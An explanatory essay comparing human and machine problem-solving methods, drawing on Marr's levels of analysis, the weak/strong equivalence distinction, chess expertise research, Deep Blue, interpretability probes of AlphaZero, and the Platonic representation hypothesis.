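# Do machines solve tasks the way people do?

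## What it means to solve a task in the same way

People can do many things without being able to say how, such as recognising a friend's face across a street or guessing how a stranger's sentence will end. Computer programs now do many of the same things, quite possibly by different steps. Cognitive scientists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century over how similar the human and machine steps are, and whether it matters if they differ.

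Part of the difficulty is that we know little about how we solve tasks ourselves. In *Cohabitation*, an essay on psychology's alliance with computing, Stevan Harnad describes the starting point: "We had no idea how the mind did anything". He recalls a classroom demonstration in which the psychologist D. O. Hebb would present two numbers, such as 7 and 2, and remind students that their response depended heavily on whether they had earlier been told to add, subtract or multiply. A student told to subtract gets 5 at once but can say very little about how.

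Language models (programs trained to predict text) write much like people, but Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* against assuming that the models use similar processes, since people and models often solve problems differently. They add in a footnote that the assumption would not help much even if it were true, because nobody has a mechanistic account of how people write either.

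A teacher who sees a pupil get twenty sums right concludes that the pupil can add and will probably get the twenty-first right too. That conclusion depends on background knowledge about how pupils add and where they make mistakes. A machine that used another method to get the same twenty right might then fail on a sum that no pupil would find hard, or it might be more reliable than any pupil, so the twenty right answers alone are not enough to judge its competence.

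In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does", and lose the game for that reason. He thought this objection was very strong, but said it need not trouble us if somebody builds a machine that plays well. His reply doesn't address a capable machine that could never pass for a person, and it leaves open what method a successful machine uses.

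### One task, two methods

A task specifies only which outputs are right for which inputs. A method, which computer scientists call an algorithm, is the series of steps and internal states that leads from the input to the output.

Two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways. The loop program starts with 1, adds 2, then adds 3, and so on up to n. The formula program computes n(n+1)/2. The formula works because writing the numbers forwards in one row and backwards in the row below gives n columns that each add up to n+1, and the two rows together contain the sum twice. Both programs return 55 for n = 10 and 500,500 for n = 1,000.

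The loop program performs 9 additions at n = 10 and 999 at n = 1,000. The formula program performs one addition, one multiplication and one halving in both cases. Someone could not tell the programs apart from their answers alone, but could from their running times, because the loop program's time grows with n while the formula program's time hardly changes.

The two programs also make different mistakes. If the loop program skips a number, its answer is too low by that number, so leaving out 7 when n = 10 gives 48 instead of 55. When n = 1,000, skipping one number lowers the total by at most 0.2 per cent. If the formula program fails to halve, its answer is exactly double the correct one. But some mistakes produce the same wrong answer. A loop that stops one number early gives 45 for n = 10, as does a formula with a minus sign in place of the plus, and the two give the same answer for every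 other n.

The method also determines which inputs a program fails on. Suppose both programs store every number as a signed 32-bit integer, so the largest number they can hold is 2,147,483,647. The formula program computes n(n+1) before halving it, and from n = 46,341 that product is too large, even though the final answer would fit. The loop program gives right answers up to n = 65,535. A tester who checked both programs on every number up to 46,340 would find no difference between them and would have no warning that the formula program fails at the next number.

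### Working out a method from outside

Psychologists face this situation with people, whose steps they cannot watch. In the textbook *Mind Body World*, Dawson (2013) follows the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn in listing side effects of a method that an observer can use to infer it. One is how long different problems take. If a calculator takes steadily longer for 9 × 1, 9 × 2, 9 × 3 and so on, it may be multiplying by repeated addition, with each extra 9 adding a fixed amount of time. Another is the sequence of intermediate states, which an observer can see on an abacus but not in someone's head. Patterns in errors are also informative. People who forget to carry from one column to the next are probably working column by column, while people who calculate on an imagined abacus should make quite different mistakes.

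In a sample exchange in Turing's paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct total is 105721. Column addition produces the wrong answer if the carry into the hundreds column is left out, so the mistake and the long pause both look human. But Turing supposed that a machine's best strategy in the game would be to answer as a person naturally would, and such a machine might pause and make mistakes to seem human. Timing and errors are good evidence about a system that is simply trying to get the answer right, but much weaker evidence about one that has been imitating people.

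An observer also cannot assume that the method is the sensible one. The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, cites an experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966. People saw a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds and, two seconds later, had to say whether a particular digit had been on it. Their response time rose with the length of the list, so they were apparently scanning it in memory. They seemed to scan to the end every time, even after finding the digit. If they had stopped there, as would be sensible, they would have confirmed digits near the start of the list faster, but position made no difference.

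Buller also argues that timing can decide between rival theories of a mental process only if each kind of step in a theory corresponds to a kind of brain state. If that is right, we can learn little from timing studies without research on the brain.

### Marr's three levels

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard scheme for separating these questions. In this scheme, an information-processing device must be explained at three levels: what it computes and why, what representations and steps it uses, and what hardware it runs on.

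Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. Shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and that returning an item cancels its price. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition is the only operation that meets all of these conditions.

That doesn't yet specify how the register adds. The designer still has to choose a representation, meaning a system of symbols or internal states that stand for the numbers, and then an algorithm that works on it. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. A power of 10 is obvious in Arabic numerals and a power of 2 in binary, while multiplication is very awkward in Roman numerals. For any given notation, there are usually several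 algorithms to choose from, some faster and some more tolerant of small inaccuracies.

The same algorithm can run on different hardware. A child who adds from right to left and carries when necessary may be using the same algorithm as the transistors in a cash register. Marr's more unusual example is a tic-tac-toe machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It runs the standard algorithm that cannot lose.

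Marr thought that experiments on perception bear most directly on the middle level, because different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits. Some of the evidence came from Marr's own work with Tomaso Poggio. They had proposed two successive algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes. Both were based on the same account of what the visual system computes, but experiments with human viewers counted against the first and supported the second.

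An account like Marr's need not have exactly three levels. Varma (2014) discusses Marr's levels alongside parallel schemes by Allen Newell, Pylyshyn and John Anderson in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*. Dawson uses four levels, adding one for a system's architecture, the basic operations from which it builds its algorithms.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same method. This distinction goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *Psychological Explanation* (1968), and Pylyshyn later developed it. Rosenberg and Mackintosh discuss Fodor's book in *On Fodor's Distinction Between Strong and Weak Equivalence in Machine Simulation* (1973).

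Buller defines two procedures as the same method if, on a machine that can run both, each intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and the states occur in the same order. For n = 10, the loop program passes through the totals 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36, 45 and 55, while the formula program goes from 11 to 110 to 55. Ten states can't be paired one to one with three, so the programs are only weakly equivalent. Dawson reports that Pylyshyn had a stricter standard, which required the same architecture as well as the same algorithm.

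Weak equivalence is easy to achieve, because any task that one algorithm can do, indefinitely many others can do too. Some philosophers have concluded that the choice among them hardly matters. Buller discusses a case from Owen Flanagan in which a computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. An observer guesses that it multiplies (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) and adds n, and correctly predicts 727 for the input 7. The programmer then reveals that the last step really adds 2n − n. Flanagan would accept either description as a genuine explanation. Buller would not, since they give incompatible accounts of the states the computer goes through. Either description is good enough for predicting answers, unless an intermediate step fails as in the 32-bit case above, but only the programmer's correctly describes how the machine works.

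Showing that a machine is strongly equivalent to a person takes a lot of work. Dawson describes the classic attempt, by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in 1972. They asked a person to think aloud while solving a puzzle in which letters stand for digits, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with the hint that D is 5. The person took twenty minutes and spoke 2,186 words. Newell and Simon turned the transcript into a map of 238 states of knowledge, including dead ends, and then wrote a program of just 14 rules that reproduced 75 to 80 per cent of the map. The match is impressive but incomplete, and it covers only one person solving one puzzle.

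### Why the level has to come first

Whether two systems work "the same way" depends on the level at which they are compared. In software, for example, a compiler translates the readable code that programmers write into instructions for the processor, and two compilers can translate the same code differently. Godbolt (2025), in *When compilers surprise you*, wrote a loop that adds up the whole numbers below a given value v and ran it through two widely used compilers. GCC kept a loop but added two numbers on each pass. Clang replaced the loop with instructions equivalent to v(v−1)/2, the closed formula for this sum.

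The Clang version sums by repeated addition if we mean the source code that Godbolt wrote, and by formula if we mean what the processor does. Godbolt's earlier article *Optimizations in C++ Compilers* has a similar case, in which the compiler splits one running total into eight subtotals and combines them at the end. This regrouping does not change the result for whole numbers, but it can for the rounded decimals that computers use for fractions, so with those the compiler has to keep to the order that the programmer wrote. Two methods can therefore be weakly equivalent for one kind of number and not for another.

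Comparisons with people need the same care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Turing seems to have believed that a machine following a formal procedure literally does the same thing as a person who calculates by following it. For a clerk with a rule book, this is plausible at the level of the algorithm but plainly false at the level of hardware. For speaking and seeing, we have no such rule book to compare with the machine's procedure.

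Linguists are now having this argument about language models. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answer critics who point out that matching human behaviour does not show what steps or hardware produce it. One critic, Philip Resnik, gives the example of sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins, which find it by echolocation. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the mechanisms may differ, but reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from a shark they could examine, including whether some more abstract description fits both animals.

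### Neural networks, and how to look inside them

Nearly all the AI programs discussed here are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A picture or a piece of text goes in as a list of numbers. Each unit of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results, applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes the outcome to further units. The final numbers are the output.

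The weights usually start out random, and the output is worthless. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this an enormous number of times with more examples. Developers choose the examples, the measure of error and the general layout of the network, but not the method the trained network uses to do its task. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, they almost never know what that method is. Turing wanted to allow machines whose builders cannot describe how they work, and then restricted the imitation game to digital computers. Neural networks are such machines and run on digital computers, so they are eligible for the game.

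Every network uses the same basic operations, whether the task is chess or translation. It multiplies, adds and applies its simple rule, so the interesting comparison with people is at Marr's middle level. Sharkey and colleagues describe a trained network as a learned algorithm in which different parts carry out different steps. Interpretability is the study of those steps. Its basic unit is the feature, a pattern of activity that responds to some recognisable property of the input or of the coming output, such as a curved edge in a picture or a word in French. A feature may involve one unit or many, and researchers dispute how often one is enough. A circuit is a set of features or other parts, and the connections between them, that carries out one step or job.

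A network may have a feature that responds to French without using it for anything. To test whether the network uses it, researchers intervene, which means they deliberately change an internal state and see whether the output changes as their account predicts. The same test works on the two summing programs. When the loop program runs with n = 10, its total is 21 just after it adds 6. If that total is raised by 100 and the program really keeps a running total, it must finish at 155. If the formula program's 110 is raised by the same amount, it must finish at 105, because it has yet to halve the number. The intervention therefore distinguishes two programs that give the same output on every ordinary input.

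Interventions on real networks are harder to interpret because nobody specified beforehand what the internal states represent. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network whose strategy for one kind of addition researchers understood only in retrospect. Even so, experimenters have more access to and control over a network than any living brain. They can stop it at any point, read every number, change one and run it again. With a person doing a sum, they mostly have to rely on response times, errors, what the person says, and recordings of brain activity.

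## The case that people and programs use different methods

Any task can be done by indefinitely many methods. If a person and a program both do a task well, it would be a coincidence for them to use the same method unless something led them both to it. Anyone who claims that they use the same method therefore needs to explain what led them to it.

The existence of many possible methods is, by itself, weak evidence that people and programs use different ones, because some methods may be much more likely than others. There are countless ways to drive from Paris to Lyon, but most drivers take the same motorway. People who expect methods to converge argue that brains and networks face similar pressures. If they are right, the number of alternatives hardly matters. The case for difference therefore needs evidence that the pressures differ, and training is the obvious place to look for it.

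### What training rewards

The clearest example is AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it works. A neural network takes in a position and puts out two things: a forecast v of the result, and a list p of probabilities for the possible moves. Training adjusts the network's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

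(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), so the first term measures the error in the forecast. The list π records how strongly a search through possible continuations favoured each move, and the second term shrinks as the network's first guesses get closer to the search's choices. The last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. Nothing in the formula refers to human games or human thinking, so a network's score doesn't depend on whether it makes its forecasts the way a person would.

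Training can also reward methods that a person would call cheating. Sharkey and colleagues mention image networks that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The networks answer correctly as long as the photographs include fingers.

The argument is weaker for language models. Their training text includes many worked solutions written by people, so training does reward following some of the steps people use, but only the ones they write down. A pupil doing long addition writes down the carry, but not how their brain got 15 from 7 and 8. A network can get from one written step to the next in any way that works.

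Sharkey and colleagues conclude that because people and networks use different representations, researchers have to reverse-engineer networks by taking them apart, guessing what each part does and testing the guesses. Their best example is a small network that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 + 7 is 4. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12, but researchers who looked inside the network found that it used a Fourier method, which turns numbers into waves.

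Some of their other evidence is about performance and supports the conclusion less well. A model with 1 per cent of GPT-3's size beats people at predicting the next word of a text, while much larger models struggled in 2023 to learn what new objects do to some simple lights, a task that a four-year-old could master. But a pocket calculator would beat a child at long multiplication even if both worked column by column, and a failure from 2023 may not persist in newer models. They also cite networks that predict the structure of a protein from its sequence, which people cannot do. This proves that networks have methods people lack, but not that they use a different method on tasks that people can do.

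### Different costs

A second reason to expect different methods is that brains and computers are slow at different things. Someone who needs two seconds per addition would take 33 minutes to add the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time, so they have good reason to look for the formula. A computer adds them so quickly that the formula would save no noticeable time.

People and programs differ in both speed and memory. Schaeffer (2001) reports in *A Gamut of Games* that IBM's chess machine Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second in its 1997 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who examined two. Chase and Simon (1973) write in *Perception in Chess* that a player can hold about five items in short-term memory. Each of Deep Blue's 30 main processors had a gigabyte of memory.

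People and programs may differ most in how much data they learn from. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions. A person looking at one position a second for sixteen hours a day would need 136 years to see that many. DeepMind used more than 5,000 specialised processors for the training, while a human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) add in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that AlphaZero and human players also have different objectives.

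The hardware is different too. Artificial networks descend from a 1943 proposal by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who treated a brain cell as a switch that is either on or off. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) contrasts such networks with the brain's wide variety of cells. This difference is at the lowest of Marr's levels, though, and doesn't by itself imply a different algorithm.

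People and programs can be expected to use different methods wherever a step is easy for one and hard for the other. This reasoning applies less to problems that are too big for either to search completely. In chess, for example, the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move, so even a very fast machine has to ignore nearly all of them.

### Skills that nobody could write down

To make a computer do a task the way people do, a programmer has to know how people do it, and for many tasks nobody knows. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to the fact that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent.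 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that we are least aware of what our minds do best. If they are right, programmers knew the least about how people do the things they are best at.

Skilled judgement is also hard for people to describe accurately. Chase and Simon thought that chess players couldn't accurately describe how they perceive the board, because the perception is too fast and probably too inaccessible to introspection.

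People often can't explain how they do a task, so they can't write their method into a program. This is a strong argument that hand-written programs use different methods from people, but it is much weaker for trained networks, since nobody writes a method into those. Training could in principle arrive at the human method without anybody being able to state it, just as children learn to recognise faces even though their parents can't explain how it is done.

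### How strong players choose a move

We can check these arguments against evidence from chess, because psychologists have studied strong players since the 1940s and engineers have published detailed accounts of the programs that beat them.

In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot (1978) asked why masters find good moves that weak players overlook. He had players think aloud while they chose a move. Masters spent their time on good moves, while weaker players spent much of theirs analysing the consequences of bad ones. He found no large difference in how far ahead they looked, and masters examined about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer. Even grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred.

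He did find a large difference in memory. After looking at an unfamiliar position for five seconds, masters and grandmasters could typically put 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back on the right squares.

Chase and Simon repeated this with a master, a good club player and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. They then scattered the same pieces at random. The master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master didn't simply have a better memory. (Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards.)

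Chase and Simon proposed that a master remembers familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A person can hold about five chunks at once, so someone who recalls twenty or more pieces must be storing four or five in each. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they also filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view. Players who put down several pieces after a single glance seldom paused for more than two seconds between them, so a longer pause in the memory task probably meant that the player was moving on to the next chunk. Chase and Simon thought that good moves come from this fast recognition, and that players acquire it through years of practice at something they once did slowly and deliberately.

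The experiment included only one master, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight, but the general picture has held up fairly well. In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's study with 22 players. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, and both groups searched much faster than players in the earlier studies, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

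In *Adaptive expert decision making*, Campitelli and Gobet gave chess players more complex positions and found that stronger players searched deeper, faster and more widely. Strong masters sometimes examined ten times as much as masters in previous studies. Campitelli and Gobet conclude that players rely on recognition or search depending on what the position demands. There may therefore be no single human method to compare with a program's, even within one player.

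### Deep Blue

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 with a method that relied on speed. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the machine had 480 special chess chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. At that rate it would examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes, while Kasparov, at Schaeffer's figure of two a second, would have examined 360.

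In three minutes, Deep Blue could on average examine every line of play to a depth of about 12 single moves, six by each side. If every position offered 25 moves, there would be 25¹², or about 60 quadrillion, such lines, and checking the final position of each would take even Deep Blue 15 years. It avoided most of this work with a standard shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose Deep Blue has found a move for White that keeps the game level. It then tries a second move and finds a reply that wins a rook for Black. The second move is already worse than the first, so Deep Blue can skip all of Black's other replies to it. Human players do the same when they drop an idea as soon as they see what is wrong with it.

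At the end of each line it searched, Deep Blue judged the position by adding up scores for features such as king safety, pinned pieces and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). Its chips could recognise about 8,000 features. The team added some of them after studying Deep Blue's 1996 defeat by Kasparov and its test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Campbell and colleagues also made it search further along forcing lines, partly because they knew that strong human players calculate far deeper than any machine could search exhaustively.

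Deep Blue and Kasparov found their candidate moves in very different ways but agreed on much of what makes a position strong. This agreement is no evidence that minds and machines converge, since people built it into Deep Blue. It fits the argument from opacity rather well. Grandmasters could explain that an exposed king is dangerous, and the engineers included that in the program. But the grandmasters couldn't explain how they notice a good move, and Deep Blue examined billions of positions instead.

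### AlphaZero

AlphaZero has no features written by people. Its search repeatedly plays out continuations from the current position, choosing moves that the network rates as likely and promising and that the search has not tried very often. The network scores the position at the end of each continuation. The search averages these scores and uses them to guide the next continuation, so it mostly explores a few good lines.

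Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero play 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program of the traditional kind. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. The researchers call this selective search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". It is certainly more human-like than Stockfish's, but the number of positions AlphaZero examines is still much closer to Stockfish's than to a person's. It examines 1/875 as many a second as Stockfish, and 40,000 times as many as Kasparov, who examined two.

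A deeper similarity might lie in the learned judgement. A master sees at once that a position is promising, and AlphaZero's network also evaluates a position without looking through continuations one by one. But the resemblance is only general, and the two could be responding to completely different things on the board.

### Looking for human concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They defined a concept as anything a program could calculate from a position, such as whether a player has both bishops or how safe the king is. They took many concepts from the chess engine Stockfish and wrote another 116 themselves. They fed AlphaZero positions from 100,000 games and recorded the activity inside its network, which has 20 layers of 16,384 numbers each.

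For each concept, layer and stage of training, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple formula that multiplies some of the numbers in a layer by fixed weights and adds them up to predict the concept's value. They scored most probes on 30,000 positions not used for fitting. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. As checks, they fitted some probes using only the board position, to find out what the network's processing had added, and others to predict random numbers, which no probe should be able to do.

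McGrath and colleagues found many concepts in AlphaZero. Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position scored above 0.75 from about the tenth layer, once training had reached 64,000 of its million steps. Other probes detected with high accuracy whether a player could capture the opponent's queen or faced checkmate on the next move. The researchers also worked out how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's evaluations, and found that the values settled close to those beginners learn from books. Material, meaning the pieces each side has left, became important first, followed by king safety and mobility.

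AlphaZero is a problem for the argument from training. It learned without seeing any human games, and nothing rewarded it for using human concepts, but it developed internal states that track many of the things human players talk about.

The match is only partial, though. Probes failed on some concepts, especially ones about pawns. Others, including threats, were easiest to read in the early layers and became harder to read later. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in another network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deep ones, which they describe as a drift towards alien representations. "Alien" seems too strong because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, a network may use a piece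 of information and then discard it, or may keep it in a form that simple probes cannot read.

They also concede that their probes show correlation, not causation. A probe can find king safety in a network that doesn't use it, or it can detect something else that usually accompanies king safety. Intervening on the network would be a better test, but chess concepts are so closely linked that changing one might create a state that never occurs in play.

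One of the mismatches has a good explanation. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 cases where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish follows exchanges of pieces to the end before it relies on its score, so the score can leave out a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero may stop searching in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The two programs divide the work between searching and scoring differently, so they represent the same position differently. The argument from costs would predict this, and a similar difference between AlphaZero and people would not be surprising.

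### Openings and chance

AlphaZero and human players also took different routes to learning chess openings. McGrath and colleagues measured how varied White's first moves were, in bits. The figure is zero if everyone always plays the same move and 4.32 if all 20 legal moves are equally common. In recorded games from before 1800 it was 0.33, since nearly everyone moved the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 in top-level play. AlphaZero's figure instead fell during training, from 4.32 to about 3. The comparison is loose because it sets one network's training against five centuries of play by many people, with only 135 games from before 1800. Two learners can also reach the same method by different routes, so this difference doesn't show that their methods differ.

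Stronger evidence comes from training AlphaZero four times with different random seeds. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies on the third move. Two of the trained networks gave about 90 per cent of their preference to bringing out the king's knight, and the other two gave almost as much to advancing the rook's pawn. Since the program's preferences can differ this much between training runs, there is little reason to expect them to match people's.

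But chess theorists consider the two replies about equally good, so training would not favour either. When McGrath and colleagues repeated their search for concepts on a second training run, the concepts developed in remarkably similar ways. Chance seems to decide between equally good options, but to have much less influence on which concepts a strong player needs. The argument from many methods is therefore right about such choices but looks doubtful for concepts.

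### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that somebody has already thought of. Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that were new to people. They used an optimisation method to find patterns of activity that might represent concepts. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples and it contained information absent from human games. For each remaining concept, they collected chess puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions.

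Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles of this kind before and after a learning phase, and all four improved. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary, and four people is a very small sample.

If the result holds up, AlphaZero has encoded chess knowledge that people had not discovered in five centuries of play, but that the best players can learn by studying examples. We can't tell from this how much of its knowledge people could learn, because the first filter had already removed everything that was hard to teach. A grandmaster who now finds AlphaZero's move may also be using a different method to find it, since the puzzles test only the answers.

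## The case that people and programs arrive at similar methods

AlphaZero may have developed much the same chess concepts in two training runs because few sets of concepts are good enough to win at its level. People who expect human and machine methods to converge argue more generally that if a task has few good solutions, any brain or program that masters it must have found one of them. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins use the term "contravariance principle" for the idea that harder goals have fewer solutions.

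The more tasks a program has to do, the fewer methods will work for all of them. A program that only has to separate photographs of snow from photographs of forest can use brightness, colour or the amount of fine detail. If it also has to name the trees, judge how far away they are and spot a deer between them, brightness won't be enough.

A program that adds numbers in a loop and one that uses a formula both give the right sum, so asking for more sums would not favour either. A time limit would favour the formula, and a second task that needs the running totals would favour the loop. The argument that shared pressures lead people and programs to similar methods therefore depends on both facing the same demands, but they differ a good deal in speed, memory and the amount of data they learn from.

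### Do networks grow alike?

The best-known version of the argument is mainly about neural networks rather than people. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs and training data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and a good enough network recovers a statistical model of the world that produced them.

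Huh and colleagues give three reasons why networks might converge on similar representations. A network that must do many tasks has fewer usable representations to choose from. A bigger network is more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and bigger networks do so more strongly, which keeps them from settling on needlessly elaborate ones. The first reason applies fairly well to people, since they also do many tasks. The third is shakier, because what is simple for a network may not be simple for a person. For example, the network that learned clock addition settled on a Fourier method.

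They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of things that occur close together from pairs picked at random. In its best possible representation, the similarity of two things a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If dogs appear in 2 per cent of scenes and leads in 1 per cent, they would appear together by chance in 0.02 per cent. If they appear together in 0.5 per cent, that is 25 times as often, and their similarity is log 25. The formula is the same whether a network learns from photographs or captions, so both kinds of network should learn the same similarities. However, the proof assumes that photographs and captions each carry all the information about a scene, and they don't. Few captions mention the lead, and no photograph can express "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is Huh and colleagues'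 own example.

### Measuring the likeness

Huh and colleagues compare two networks by checking which inputs each one treats as similar. The numbers inside the networks can't be compared one by one, because they stand for different things and one network may have more of them. The researchers feed both networks the same inputs and find each input's nearest neighbours in each network, say the ten other inputs with the most similar internal representations. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common, so networks that share an average of four neighbours out of ten score 0.4.

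Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more test tasks represented images more similarly, while the weak ones varied. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and scored each pairing of models by the share of nearest neighbours they had in common. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, but the score only reached 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected from unrelated representations on the 1,024 picture-caption pairs. So the language models had learned something from text alone about which pictures belong together. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a lot or a little. Longer captions raised the score, so part of the gap probably comes from what captions leave out.

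Some of the similarity between networks may come from the researchers who design them rather than from the world. Huh and colleagues point out that AI researchers often set out to imitate people and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some common similarity scores need correction because they rise with the size of the networks, even when the networks have nothing in common. Wide layers, which contain many numbers, resemble each other a little by chance. Deep networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. Two networks of 12 layers have 144 pairs and two of 40 layers have 1,600, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

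To correct for this, they shuffle which caption goes with which picture and repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. Only the part of the real score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores counts. If that threshold is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 shrinks to (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One popular score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore match vision models more closely in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues consider this a refinement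 of the hypothesis, not a refutation.

The details remain in dispute. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the large-scale pattern of relations also converges, and that only agreement on exact distances weakens. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that even real convergence would not establish that the networks represent a single underlying reality. The networks' growing agreement about neighbours looks solid, but the idea that they represent one reality looks much less so.

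The hypothesis applies to people only if it extends to brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that, if it does, larger models, models trained on more kinds of task, and models that handle both pictures and text should all match brain recordings better.

### The same information, but the same steps?

If the hypothesis is also true of people, it would mean only that people and networks hold similar information, not that they use the same method. Two doctors can read the same chart and reason from it in quite different ways.

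In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. In each model, they found the first layer from which a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be right. The average similarity between the models' internal representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that the models take in a problem in similar ways but don't share a reasoning strategy.

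There is little reason to trust the early figure of 0.875. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA scores are inflated, and in a separate check by Usama and Chang, networks with random weights scored higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The fall to 0.274 is harder to explain by inflation, since wide layers should inflate the later scores too. But it still may not reflect different reasoning. The last layers prepare an output, and these models divide text into different sets of word pieces, so those layers would have to differ even if the models had reasoned identically.

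On the science questions and the misconceptions, the models were more alike on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved. On mathematics problems, they were more alike on the easy ones (0.89) than on the hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs an independent test, but it is what one would expect if shared pressures lead to similar methods.

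### The dispute over language

It is natural to expect people and language models to process language in similar ways, because the models learn from text that people wrote. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) argues that the models can serve as "model systems" for studying language, though they don't replace linguistic theory.

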